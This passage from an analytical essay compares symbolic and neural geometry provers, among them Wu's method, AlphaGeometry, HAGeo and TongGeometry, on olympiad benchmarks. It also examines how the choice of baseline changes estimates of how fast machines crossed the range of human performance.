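| Wu's method with DD | 15 to 21, perhaps 18 |
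| Wu's method with DD and heuristics | 15 to 23 |

The ranges come from arithmetic. Running JGEX's deductive database on the released files would narrow them to single numbers, but JGEX uses a different list of rules from the published DD, so it might not score exactly 7.

Nobody published such a score before 2024, and nobody seems to have tried. The test set did not exist yet, and a researcher would have had to pick the problems, translate each one by hand and know that two old provers complement each other. The estimate describes what existing software could have done if a skilled user had run it on a modern laptop.

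### What a combined score can show

An obvious objection to both combinations is that they had to succeed. If one prover solves 15 problems and another solves 25, accepting a proof from either will solve at least 25, even if the provers are unrelated or uninteresting. The combination contains no new idea and proves nothing that its parts could not prove separately.

Sinha and colleagues answer that the result shows algebraic and synthetic methods have complementary strengths. The size of the gain is informative because it could have been small. If problems ranked the same in difficulty for every prover, the stronger method would solve everything the weaker one did, and the combined scores would be 15 and 25.

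Wu's method solves half of the problems, so if its successes were unrelated to those of another prover, it would solve about half of whatever that prover leaves unsolved. The combined scores would then be 22 with DD+AR and 27.5 with AlphaGeometry. The actual scores are 21 and 27. A problem that is hard for one kind of prover is therefore hardly more likely to be hard for the other, which supports the authors' reply. But the gain is also no larger than one would expect from any second prover that solved an unrelated half of the test.

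They might do so if they exchanged facts, as DD and AR do. For example, Wu's method could confirm that an intermediate claim is true before a synthetic prover tries to prove it, but Sinha and colleagues did not try this.

How much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. As a baseline, 21 is legitimate, because the question is how many problems people could solve with the symbolic programs they have, and they can use two. Sinha and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about the 27, calling the combination of Wu's method with AlphaGeometry the first AI system to outperform a gold medallist at IMO geometry. The average gold medallist scores 25.9, so AlphaGeometry alone is 0.9 below, and the two problems added by Wu's method, a procedure from 1978, put the combination 1.1 above.

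A combined score also includes any mistakes in either part. Duan and colleagues reject AlphaGeometry's proof of 2020 P1, whose ninth step assumes without proof that three points lie on one line. Newclid's developers could not reproduce the proof either. Without it, the combination scores 26 instead of 27, unless Wu's method also solves the problem. Duan and colleagues nevertheless repeat the score of 27 when they describe earlier work. A score of 26 is still above the gold average, but only by a tenth of a problem.

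The AlphaGeometry2 paper, which shares several authors with the original, lists both scores, 21 and 27 out of 30. It objects only to the claim about gold medallists, because the thirty problems are a subset of IMO geometry. On the full set of fifty, the first AlphaGeometry solved 27. The two problems added by Wu's method would raise that to 29, compared with averages of 27.1 for bronze medallists and 40.9 for gold. Wu's method might solve some of the remaining 21 problems, but the paper gives no score for it on the larger set.

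## Solving the same problems with random and rule-based auxiliary points

In December 2025 Duan and colleagues tested choosing auxiliary points at random, which AlphaGeometry's score table did not include. They then added a few rules about which points look promising. The resulting prover, HAGeo, uses no neural network.

### How HAGeo chooses points

Like AlphaGeometry, HAGeo first runs a DD+AR engine on the problem as stated. If the engine gets stuck, the program adds points in this way:

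1. It takes a numerical drawing of the figure and calculates where simple constructions would put a new point. The constructions are midpoints, reflections, feet of perpendiculars, and intersections of lines and circles.
2. It keeps a point as a candidate if the point also lies on a line or circle that the construction does not guarantee. It adds some completely random constructions to the list for variety.
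3. It picks one candidate at random and adds it to the figure.
4. It repeats these steps for up to six rounds, then runs the engine on the enlarged figure.
5. If the engine finds no proof, the program starts again from the original figure. On IMO-AG-30 it makes up to 4,096 attempts.

One of the heuristics concerns reflections. In the triangle with A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), the orthocentre is H = (1, 1) and the midpoint of BC is L = (2, 0). Reflecting H in L gives X = (3, −1). The circumcircle has centre (2, 1) and radius √5, and X is √5 from that centre, so it lies on the circle. The definition of a reflection doesn't imply this, so X becomes a candidate auxiliary point.

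The drawing suggests the point, but the engine receives X only as the reflection of H in L and still has to prove that X lies on the circle. This is easy here because BC and HX bisect each other, so BHCX is a parallelogram and XC is parallel to BH. Since BH is an altitude, XC is perpendicular to AC, and XB is perpendicular to AB for the same reason. B and C therefore lie on the circle with diameter AX, which is the circumcircle of ABC. The new point connects the orthocentre to the circumcircle, which is often what an olympiad proof needs.

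The program recalculates the candidates after each round, so later points can build on earlier ones. The heuristics published with the deductive database in 2000 did not allow this.

HAGeo can also define an existing point a second time. If a point of the figure lies on several lines and circles, the program may add the intersection of two of them under a new name and let the engine prove that the two points coincide. AlphaGeometry's engine rejects overlapping points and has no rules for concluding that two points are the same. Sicca and colleagues describe how this causes a problem on 2011 P6, where the task is to show that two circles touch. A published solution constructs a point K from another pair of circles and proves that K is the point of contact, but AlphaGeometry can't reproduce this argument.

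### Results on the thirty problems

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| HAGeo's engine alone | 15 |
| Engine with random points | 25 in the preprint, 24 in the published version |
| AlphaGeometry, without its faulty proof | 24 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

The score for random points is the only score that changed between the preprint and the version that Duan and colleagues presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026. With either figure, random points do about as well as AlphaGeometry.

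An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads, each within 20 seconds, so its success doesn't seem limited to the thirty problems, which the team could have had in mind when choosing the heuristics.

HAGeo failed on only two problems, so it must have solved at least three of the five that AlphaGeometry couldn't. One is 2008 P6, which Duan and colleagues show proved with two auxiliary points, both feet of perpendiculars. Sicca and colleagues had argued that engines of this kind could not prove it. The problem concerns the point where two common tangents of a pair of circles meet. Two circles can have four common tangents, which meet in six points, and the theorem is true for only one of those points. AlphaGeometry's engine is given the same facts for all six, so they reasoned that any proof would also "prove"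 the false cases. HAGeo's language can specify the external tangents, and its engine checks some conditions on the drawing, which may be how it singles out the right point.

HAGeo's lead over AlphaGeometry, 28 to 24, is small for a test of thirty problems. Suppose HAGeo solved every problem that AlphaGeometry did, plus four more. If each of those four had been equally likely to be solved by either program alone, the same program would have solved all four one time in eight. We therefore can't conclude from this test that HAGeo is better, but the result shows that a prover can reach AlphaGeometry's level without a neural network.

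### The faulty step in 2020 P1

AlphaGeometry's score falls from 25 to 24 because of the ninth step in its proof of 2020 P1. The step uses two equal pairs of full-angles:

- ∠OPM = ∠ONM
- ∠ODE = ∠ONE

Since P and M lie on the line AM, the first equality means that PO makes the same angle with AM as NO makes with NM. Since D and E lie on the line AZ, the second means that DO makes the same angle with AZ as NO makes with NE. AlphaGeometry concludes that ∠(PO, AM) = ∠(DO, AZ). This follows only if M, N and E are collinear, which the proof never establishes.

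Duan and colleagues suspect a programming error. The fault means the published proof should not count, but since the theorem is true, AlphaGeometry may still be able to prove it.

Sicca and colleagues found a subtler flaw in the proof of 2009 P2. The proof adds a point D where two circles meet but doesn't specify which of the two intersections D is. AlphaGeometry's drawing happened to use one of them, and two later steps are false if D is the other. Duan and colleagues still count this problem as solved, and a strict marker might accept the proof once someone had specified the point. Both cases show why it matters that a person checked HAGeo's proofs. Duan and colleagues do not report a similar check of the proofs found with random points.

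### A larger set with difficulty ratings

Duan and colleagues also built a larger test, HAGeo-409. They collected more than 2,000 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving and asked GPT-4o to translate them into HAGeo's language. Fewer than 20% of the translations were usable and passed a numerical check, so the team corrected many others by hand. From more than 1,000 translated problems, they kept those with a difficulty rating and added about 50 from ShuZhiMi, a Chinese app for olympiad problems. The ratings run from 1 to 7 and are averages of scores given by the app's users.

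On this scale, the problems in IMO-AG-30 average 2.85 and those in the new set 3.47. The distribution matters more than the average:

| Rating | IMO-AG-30 | HAGeo-409 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 21 | 161 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | 112 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 71 |
| 5 to 6 | 3 | 43 |
| 6 to 7 | 0 | 22 |

Of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, 24 have a rating below 4. Methods that solve all 24 could therefore get similar scores even if they differ quite a lot in strength, because only six harder problems remain to distinguish them.

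The larger set does separate them. The table gives the number of problems that each method solved, with the number of attempts in brackets.

| Rating | Problems | Engine alone | AlphaGeometry | Random (2,048) | HAGeo (2,048) | HAGeo (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 75 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 20 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
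| 5 to 6 | 43 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 103 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |
| Share | | 25.2% | 43.3% | 49.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |

Adding random points solves 27 more problems than AlphaGeometry does, and the entire lead comes from problems rated below 4 in difficulty. On harder problems the two methods solve the same number, mostly because neither solves many. HAGeo solves more than either at every difficulty level, but even with 8,192 attempts it solves only two of the 22 hardest problems.

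The comparison between HAGeo and random points is the cleanest in the table, because both use the same engine and the same number of attempts. With 2,048 attempts, HAGeo solved 59 more problems than random points did. Giving the random method four times as many attempts raised its score only from 204 to 218, still far below HAGeo's score with 2,048. Almost any way of adding points does well on the thirty olympiad problems, but the choice of points matters a great deal on a harder test, where a good neural network could in principle help.

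### Why the older heuristics stopped at 18

Trinh and colleagues had also tried DD+AR with hand-written heuristics and solved only 18 problems. Random points solved many more on HAGeo's engine, which suggests that something was wrong with the old heuristics or the engine they ran on.

Duan and colleagues blame the rules, and give this example: if M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD, add P, the midpoint of AD. The rule makes sense because MP is then parallel to BD, and NP is parallel to AC. But it applies only when the figure contains two midpoints, and it adds P whether or not P has a special position in that figure. Random choice can, given enough attempts, produce points that fit none of the rules, which a fixed list of rules never can. HAGeo uses the drawing itself to find which points are special.

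A lack of computing power is a less likely explanation for the gap of ten problems. Duan and colleagues measured an average run time of 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's engine on the thirty problems. At that speed, the 250 workers that Trinh and colleagues used could have run the engine over 30,000 times per problem in their 1.5 hours, compared with HAGeo's 4,096 attempts. Added points slow the engine down, so the real number would be lower, but probably not low enough to explain the gap.

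Part of the difference may come from HAGeo's engine, which allows coinciding points and treats lines and circles as objects in their own right. This could let it finish proofs that DD+AR could not, even with the same auxiliary points.

### What the comparison with AlphaGeometry leaves open

AlphaGeometry's neural network improved results on its own engine, where replacing the old heuristics with the language model raised the score from 18 to 25. Duan and colleagues show that another engine can reach the same score with random points. They don't show how random points would have done on AlphaGeometry's engine, or how AlphaGeometry's network would do on theirs.

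The engines differ most in speed. HAGeo's took an average of 1.75 seconds on the thirty problems, about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. Part of the gain comes from rewriting rules so that the program has fewer combinations to check. One old rule needed two facts about the same lines:

∠(l₁, l₂) = ∠(m₁, m₂) and ∠(l₁, l₃) = ∠(m₁, m₃) imply ∠(l₂, l₃) = ∠(m₂, m₃)

The new rule needs only one:

∠(l₁, l₂) = ∠(m₁, m₂) implies ∠(l₁, m₁) = ∠(l₂, m₂)

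Applying the new rule to each of the old rule's two facts shows that all three l's make the same angle with their corresponding m's, so the old conclusion still follows. The program no longer has to search for matching pairs of facts.

On the 409 problems, Duan and colleagues tried to allow for speed by setting the number of attempts at 2,048, which they considered roughly comparable to the number of times AlphaGeometry ran its engine. However, they limited every run to 60 seconds, and an engine that averaged 43 seconds on easier problems would often exceed that. They also had to shrink AlphaGeometry's search to fit their 64-core machine and 1.5-hour limit, so it carried 16 figures forward per round for 8 rounds instead of 512 figures for 16 rounds. When Trinh and colleagues reduced the number of figures to 8, AlphaGeometry solved 21 olympiad problems instead of 25, so the smaller search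 probably reduced the number it solved here too.

It is hard to tell how much this lowered the score. In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a score of only 112 for AlphaGeometry on the same set, after leaving out five problems that its language could not express. They carried 512 figures forward for four rounds and allowed an hour per problem. A slow engine may not have finished this search in the time, which could explain why it solved fewer problems than the narrower search that solved 177. The translations of the problems may also have differed. As with Wu's method, two groups ran the same published system and got very different scores, in this case 65 problems apart.

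### Neural and non-neural points on the same engine

A clean test would run the same engine with auxiliary points chosen at random, by heuristics or by a neural network, and give each method the same number of attempts. The closest experiments so far each lack part of this.

Sicca and colleagues argued in 2024 that the engine mattered more than the language model, since the model's lead over heuristics was small on the 231 easier problems. They focused on rewriting the engine and did not test random points.

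Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, compared several neural networks on two engines. Their own engine, Euclidea, uses rules modelled on Euclid's *Elements* instead of full-angles, so it can tell an angle from its supplement. They asked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest points, and also trained a model of their own on 100,000 synthetic problems. These are the numbers solved on IMO-AG-30:

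| Engine | Alone | With GPT-4o | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With a model trained on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD+AR | 14 | 17 | 17 | 25 (AlphaGeometry) |
| Euclidea | 16 | 17 | 17 | 22 |

Training on geometry clearly helps, since the general models add only one to three problems and the trained ones add six and eleven. Li and colleagues report that the general models mostly solved problems needing at most one extra point. Without a row for random points, the table can't show how much of the trained models' gain comes from choosing points well. Random points added nine or ten problems on HAGeo's engine, more than Li and colleagues' trained model added on Euclidea. Euclidea may be slower or less able to use the extra points, but only a run with random points on Euclidea could test this.

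In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu and colleagues wrote a fast engine and ran it with their own version of HAGeo's heuristics, because they could not obtain HAGeo's code. They then replaced the heuristics with neural networks of two billion parameters, trained on synthetic problems. One network took only text as input, and the other also took a diagram.

| Source of points on the GenesisGeo engine | IMO-AG-30 | 95 IMO problems | HAGeo-409, less five problems |
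|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo-style heuristics, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Network with text only | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Network with text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

The text-only network, the one most like AlphaGeometry's, gains two problems on the small test and none on either of the larger ones. The network that also takes diagrams as input does better on all three tests, but its lead on the largest is eight problems out of 404. Adding auxiliary points without a network gives nearly all of the improvement over the bare engine.

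Zhu and colleagues caution that the budgets are not directly comparable. The heuristics get 8,192 runs of the engine, each with up to six new points. The networks add up to four points, one at a time, with 32 suggestions per figure and at most 512 figures kept after each step, which allows up to about 34,000 extended figures. By that count the networks had the larger budget, so the comparison probably doesn't understate their advantage. But the networks can't add more than four points to a figure, and Zhu and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to problems that need longer chains of added points.

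They also ran the same heuristics on other engines, which shows how much depends on the engine:

| Engine, with HAGeo-style heuristics and 8,192 attempts | IMO-AG-30 | HAGeo-409, less five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Newclid 3.0 | 23 | 249 |
| Engine of AlphaGeometry2, AlphaGeometry's successor | 25 | 231 |
| GenesisGeo | 26 | 270 |

On the largest set, changing the engine changes the score by up to 39 problems, while replacing heuristics with the better network changes it by eight. HAGeo's score of 287, which includes the five extra problems, is higher than that of any system in Zhu and colleagues' comparison that has a published result on this set, including their own networks.

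These experiments suggest that a trained network chooses points about as well as good heuristics, and perhaps slightly better when it is given the diagram. They don't test purely random points on the GenesisGeo engine, so they don't measure how much better the network does than chance. If random points fell as far behind the heuristics there as they did on HAGeo's engine, the network would be well ahead of chance on the larger set, though only barely ahead of the heuristics.

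## Later neural systems on wider test sets

On IMO-AG-30, the best heuristics and the best networks score within two problems of each other, and each leaves few problems unsolved. If neural guidance has a larger advantage, it should show on a harder test, or on one not filtered to suit a particular program. One candidate is the full set of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which contains 45 problems, or 50 after translators split some of them.

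The first AlphaGeometry solves 27 of the 50 items (54%), compared with 83% of the original 30. Its language can express only 33 of the 50 (66%), and it solves 82% of those. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from the 17 items that its language cannot express.

### How AlphaGeometry2 raised the score

Chervonyi and colleagues released *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* as a preprint in February 2025, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it that October. AlphaGeometry2 solves 42 of the 50 problems, 1.1 more than the average gold medallist.

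| On the fifty items | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items its language can express | 33 | 44 |
| Items solved | 27 | 42 |
| Share solved of those it can express | 82% | 95% |
| Share solved of all fifty | 54% | 84% |

AlphaGeometry2 failed on only two problems that its language can express, 2018 P6 and 2023 P6. Between nine and eleven of the 15 additional problems it solved were therefore problems the old program could not attempt. The network helped solve some of these, but people first had to extend the language so that the program could attempt them.

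The extensions cover four kinds of problem:

- questions that ask for the size of an angle or a ratio
- equations that add up several angles or lengths
- statements about moving points, such as "when X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle"
- figures in which a point has to meet three conditions at once

An example of the last kind is a triangle with incentre I and IA = 2IB. Two angle bisectors determine I, so the condition IA = 2IB restricts the triangle itself, and the figure cannot be drawn one point at a time. AlphaGeometry2 starts from a rough guess and adjusts all the coordinates together until every condition holds. This produced drawings for 43 of the 44 items. Six items beyond these 44 involve inequalities or a variable number of points. They still cannot be expressed in the language and count as failures.

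Whether a language can express a problem depends partly on how the translator states it. The task in 2024 P4 is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°. Chervonyi and colleagues cite it as a problem that needs the new equations, but the TongGeometry team entered the goal as ∠KIL = ∠XPY, which is equivalent for full-angles.

### A faster engine with almost the same reach

The rewritten DD+AR engine is over 300 times faster than the old one. On 25 IMO problems that DD+AR can't solve alone, the old version took 1,180 seconds in total and the new one took 3.4. The old engine averaged about 47 seconds per problem, close to what Duan and colleagues measured.

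Part of the speed comes from a C++ version of the Gaussian elimination and part from a better search. To find similar triangles, the old engine had to check, in the worst case, a number of candidates that grows with the eighth power of the number of points. The new engine calculates a value for the shape of the triangle formed by each triple of points and stores it in a table. Triangles with the same value are similar.

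The engine can also give one point two names, a technique HAGeo later adopted. The team otherwise kept the engine's deductive strength roughly the same. Without added points, the engine solves 15 of the thirty problems, one more than the old engine.

The language model changed more. It builds on Google's Gemini models and was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of these need auxiliary points, compared with 9% in the first AlphaGeometry's data. Along with the problem, the model receives three lists of facts: those the engine has derived, additional ones it could derive if the goal were true, and others that hold in the drawing but are not derived in either way. The second list lets the model work backwards from the goal.

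Several beam searches then run in parallel with different networks and settings. Some add one point at a time, and others add several at once. When one search proves a fact about the original figure, it stores the fact in a database that the other searches can use.

### How much the network adds

| AlphaGeometry2 | IMO-AG-30 | All fifty items |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| With one search tree | 28 | 38 |
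| With several trees that share facts | 30 | 42 |

The full system solves 26 of the fifty problems by adding points. The network's single most likely suggestion solves only two of these, 32 varied suggestions without a tree search solve nine, and a full tree search solves 22. Most of the gain therefore depends on testing thousands of suggestions with a fast engine, but the network has clearly learned something about where to put points, since it solves nine problems in 32 tries.

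The network may not need to learn very much. After 250 training steps, a tiny part of the full training, one network with one search tree solved 27 of the 50 problems. The engine alone solved 16 and the fully trained network solved 38, so those 250 steps produced half of the gain. Several changes to the network made no difference to the number solved: using a different vocabulary, training in ordinary English instead of the geometry language, training first on other mathematics, and adding a picture of the figure to the input. Some of these variants did help when the team combined them with other networks, because they suggested different points.

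As in 2024, the engine alone is a weak baseline because it can't add points. A better baseline is the score of 25 that Zhu and colleagues got on the same engine with HAGeo-style heuristics and 8,192 attempts per problem. That is similar to the number of extended figures that one search tree tests, which is at most about 9,200 with the settings Chervonyi and colleagues found best. The engine scores 15 alone, 25 with heuristics, and 28 with one tree and a trained network. Ten of the thirteen extra problems therefore do not require a network, and a lead of three out of thirty could be chance.

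The same comparison on all fifty problems would be more informative, but neither the heuristics nor Wu's method has a published score on that set. Wu's method would not necessarily do worse there, because an algebraic prover can treat a condition such as IA = 2IB as one more equation, while a program that builds figures point by point has trouble with it. Wu's method still could not handle inequalities.

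Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry2 on 30 of the hardest problems from the IMO shortlists, the lists of proposed problems from which the jury chooses each year's paper. None had appeared in the contest, and all could be stated in the new language. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20, so this test can still distinguish between good systems, but again no other prover has a score on it.

One of AlphaGeometry2's shortlist proofs is the best evidence that a network can find proofs that simpler methods would miss. In problem G7 of 2009, I is the incentre of a triangle ABC, and X, Y and Z are the incentres of the triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The problem is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, then ABC is too. Every earlier solution the team knew of used calculation or an argument by contradiction with inequalities. AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points, most of them centres of circles, and finished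 by chasing angles and ratios. HAGeo adds points for at most six rounds per attempt, so it could not have found this proof, though a shorter one may exist.

### TongGeometry

Zhang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University reached 30 out of 30 with a different method. They released *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* as a preprint in December 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in January 2026.

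TongGeometry represents figures as a tree that starts from an empty page, with each branch adding one construction. To produce training data, the program searched this tree for 30 days on 10,368 processor cores and collected 6.7 billion problems that need auxiliary points, whereas the first AlphaGeometry was trained on 9 million such problems.

TongGeometry starts from the given figure and uses two language models to search for a proof. The policy model suggests the next construction. The value model estimates how many more constructions a proof will need, and the program follows the branches with low estimates. AlphaGeometry's beam search has no such estimate.

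| Method | IMO-AG-30 | 225 olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | 14 | 74 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry's engine | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry with the policy model only | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry with both models | 30 | 183 |

TongGeometry's deductive database, without a neural network or added points, solves 18 of the thirty problems, more than the average contestant. On the 225 problems, it comes within one of the complete AlphaGeometry system. Better rules and a better program helped about as much on that set as AlphaGeometry's neural network did.

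The two models then add 82 of the 225 problems, a large gain of 36 percentage points. The policy model accounts for most of this gain. The value model adds six problems on this set and two on the 30-problem set, 2000 P6 and 2008 P6. HAGeo solved 2008 P6 without a policy or value model. Its heuristics added 39 points to its own engine on the 409-problem set with 2,048 attempts, and 45 points with 8,192. The problems and engines differ, so the two systems' gains can't be ranked, and Zhang and colleagues did not try random or rule-based points on TongGeometry's engine.

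The 225 problems are also less independent of the training data than they look. Statistics from 196 olympiad problems guided the search for training data, and the test problems come from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues state that no test problem appears in the training data, but the search favoured constructions common in these problems. AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 started from purely random figures to avoid this.

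TongGeometry solved each of the thirty problems within 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card, a fraction of the computing resources AlphaGeometry needs. It is weakest on problems that require long chains of added points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data, where examples become exponentially rarer as the number of added points grows. They claimed in the preprint that the system outperformed gold medallists, but in the abstract of the journal version they limited the claim to "average top human competitors on this specific dataset".

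### Language models without a geometry engine

Two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model built for long reasoning, each scored 0 out of 50 in the AlphaGeometry2 results. Zhang and colleagues found that such models often used faulty logic and made up intermediate results.

At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind still used a separate system, AlphaGeometry2, for geometry. The company's main prover, AlphaProof, works in Lean, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) leaves geometry out of its set of past IMO problems because of gaps in Lean's library. AlphaGeometry2 proved the 2024 geometry problem within 30 seconds by adding a single point, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the proof full marks.

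In July 2025 the separate system was no longer necessary. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of Gemini in Deep Think mode had solved five of the six IMO problems perfectly, scoring 35 of 42 points. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* lists geometry among the areas it solved, and the exam's only geometry problem was the second. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that the model used no tools, but he also quotes the company as saying that it had trained this version on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on the same exam. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said the model worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access.

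A language model that writes proofs in ordinary prose can use either a synthetic argument or coordinates. Coordinates are an attractive choice for the geometry problem in the IMO (2025) paper. Two circles with centres M and N, the first smaller than the second, meet at A and B. The line MN meets the first circle at C and the second at D, with C, M, N and D in that order. P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the two circles again at E and F, and H is the orthocentre of triangle PMN. The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F.

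Put A = (0, 1), B = (0, −1), C = (c, 0) and D = (d, 0). Since M is equally far from A and C, its first coordinate is (c − 1/c)/2, and N's is (d − 1/d)/2. The other points also have coordinates without square roots:

- P = ((c + d)/2, (cd + 1)/2)
- H = ((c + d)/2, −(cd + 1)/(2cd))

Working out E and F in the same way, one finds that the radius of the circle BEF and the distance from its centre to the line through H are both

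(c + d) · √((c² + 1)(d² + 1)) / (−4cd)

The two are equal, so the line touches the circle. The proof needs no auxiliary point, but it does need a good choice of unknowns, because starting from the centres and radii would have brought in square roots. Because the first circle is smaller, c + d is positive, which excludes a degenerate case where B, E and F lie on one line.

According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Deep Think seems to approach geometry more conceptually than other models do, and it relies much less on coordinates. Epoch tested a version that scored at bronze level on the 2025 problems, so the finding may not apply to the stronger version that won gold.

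One solved problem is also weaker evidence than a test of fifty. In *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) still describe specialised systems such as AlphaGeometry2 as dominant in geometry, and attribute this to general models' weak sense of which points to add. Their system, InternGeometry, is a language-model agent that proposes intermediate statements as well as auxiliary points.

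### What a classical baseline would have to do now

AlphaGeometry and Wu's method could be compared fairly because both started from problems that a person had already translated into formal language. Gemini and OpenAI's model worked from the contest problems as written, which a classical prover can't take as input. A baseline for these models therefore has to include a translator, and the obvious choice is another language model.

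AlphaGeometry2 suggests how well a classical prover could do if a language model translated the problems for it. Chervonyi and colleagues showed Gemini several dozen translated examples, asked it for five translations of each new problem and had it merge them into one. It translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems correctly. With this translator, even a perfect prover would solve at most 33 of the fifty problems, fewer than the average silver medallist. Better translators will raise that limit, which comes from the language model rather than the classical method. By the 2025 olympiad, the full pipeline could solve the geometry problem from its ordinary wording in 20 seconds.

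A general language model also has no separate proof engine, whereas AlphaGeometry is still a prover without its network. The language model can therefore be compared with a classical prover only as a complete system. This comparison can still show whether a problem was hard. If Wu's method proves a theorem in five seconds, a language model that proves it with coordinates has shown that it can carry out a long calculation reliably, but not that it has found an idea older software lacked.

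Checking the proofs also takes work. A symbolic engine records the rule behind every step, so software can check each one, apart from gaps such as unstated side conditions, but a person has to read a proof written in prose. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the people who settle marks at the contest explains that a clean proof using an expected approach is quick to grade, while a messy and unusual one has to be worked through to see whether it is valid. This is manageable for one geometry problem a year, but scoring a general model on all fifty items would require fifty such readings.

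## How the baseline changes the measured speed of progress

Provers have been able to solve all thirty problems in IMO-AG-30 since the end of 2024, so they have crossed the range of human performance on this test. The measured speed of that progress depends on the baseline used for performance before AlphaGeometry, because each baseline gives a different starting point.

### AlphaGeometry's gain as a share of the human range

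The average gold medallist (25.9) is 10.7 problems ahead of the average contestant (15.2). The share of this gap that AlphaGeometry crossed is the part of its lead over the baseline that lies above 15.2, divided by 10.7.

| Baseline | Score | AlphaGeometry's lead | Part inside the human range | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first run | 10 | 15 | 9.8 | 92% |
| Wu's method, re-run | 15 | 10 | 9.8 | 92% |
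| DD+AR with heuristics | 18 | 7 | 7 | 65% |
| Wu's method with DD+AR | 21 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Random points on HAGeo's faster engine | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The share is the same in the first two rows, although the re-run raised the score of Wu's method by half. Both scores are below the range, and progress below it doesn't count. The re-run reduced the gap between the machines' starting score and the bottom of the range from 5.2 problems to 0.2.

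The lower end of the range is a choice. AI Impacts usually starts with beginners, who would probably solve none of these problems. On a range from 0 to 25.9, AlphaGeometry's lead over the first run of Wu's method is 58% of the range. Its lead is 39% over the re-run, 27% over the heuristics and 15% over Wu's method with DD+AR. The five problems that Sinha and colleagues added to the baseline therefore reduce the lead by a third, from 58% to 39% of the range.

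One problem is 9% of the narrower range, so small corrections matter. Reducing AlphaGeometry's score to 24 to account for its faulty proof would lower the first four shares in the table to 82%, 82%, 56% and 28%.

Human marks are also a problematic unit for measuring progress. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals a "fickle metric", because people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons, while the gold threshold depends only on human scores. For example, the third problem of 2021, a geometry problem, is very hard for people, but Wu's method proved it within five seconds. A program that solves such a problem can cross 9% of the human range without doing anything that older software could not.

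### When machines entered the range

AlphaGeometry fell 0.9 problems short of the upper end of the range, the average gold medalist's score. Two later results in 2024 exceeded that score. In April, AlphaGeometry and Wu's method, run side by side, solved 27 problems (26 without the faulty proof), and in December TongGeometry solved 30. The range was therefore crossed in 2024, and how long that took depends on when the crossing began.

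| What first brought machines into the range | Date | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry and its new engine | January 2024 | 3 to 11 months |
| JGEX, with Wu's method and its deductive database | 2008 to 2011 | 13 to 16 years |
| The deductive database of 2000, next to an older program for Wu's method | 2000 | 24 years |
| Wu's paper | 1978 | 46 years |

The 1978 date is not credible, because Wu reported no computer run, and even on a modern laptop his method alone solves 15 problems, just below the threshold. The dates of 2000 and 2008 to 2011 both assume that a deductive database solves at least one problem that Wu's method misses, which is likely, though nobody has published the result.

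The estimate is also sensitive to how solutions are counted, because the old provers were so close to the edge of the range. Some of the translated problems require less than the contest did, so a stricter count could put the provers back outside the range. But counting only contestants' complete solutions would lower the human average and put the provers inside the range.

If the two provers in JGEX together solve 18 problems, a guess between the known limits of 15 and 21, they had covered 26% of the range by about 2011. The score then stayed the same until AlphaGeometry covered another 65% in one publication. A traversal time of thirteen years would therefore reflect a long pause rather than steady progress. The pause probably had more to do with how few people worked on olympiad geometry than with how hard the range was to cross.

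The history of Go also allows two readings. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes how programs went from weaker than a child to stronger than any person in about twenty years, but from never having won an even game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol in about six months. However, many Go programs were rated in the years before the jump, while the intermediate scores in geometry all come from people who later ran old software.

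### Could an older computer have done it?

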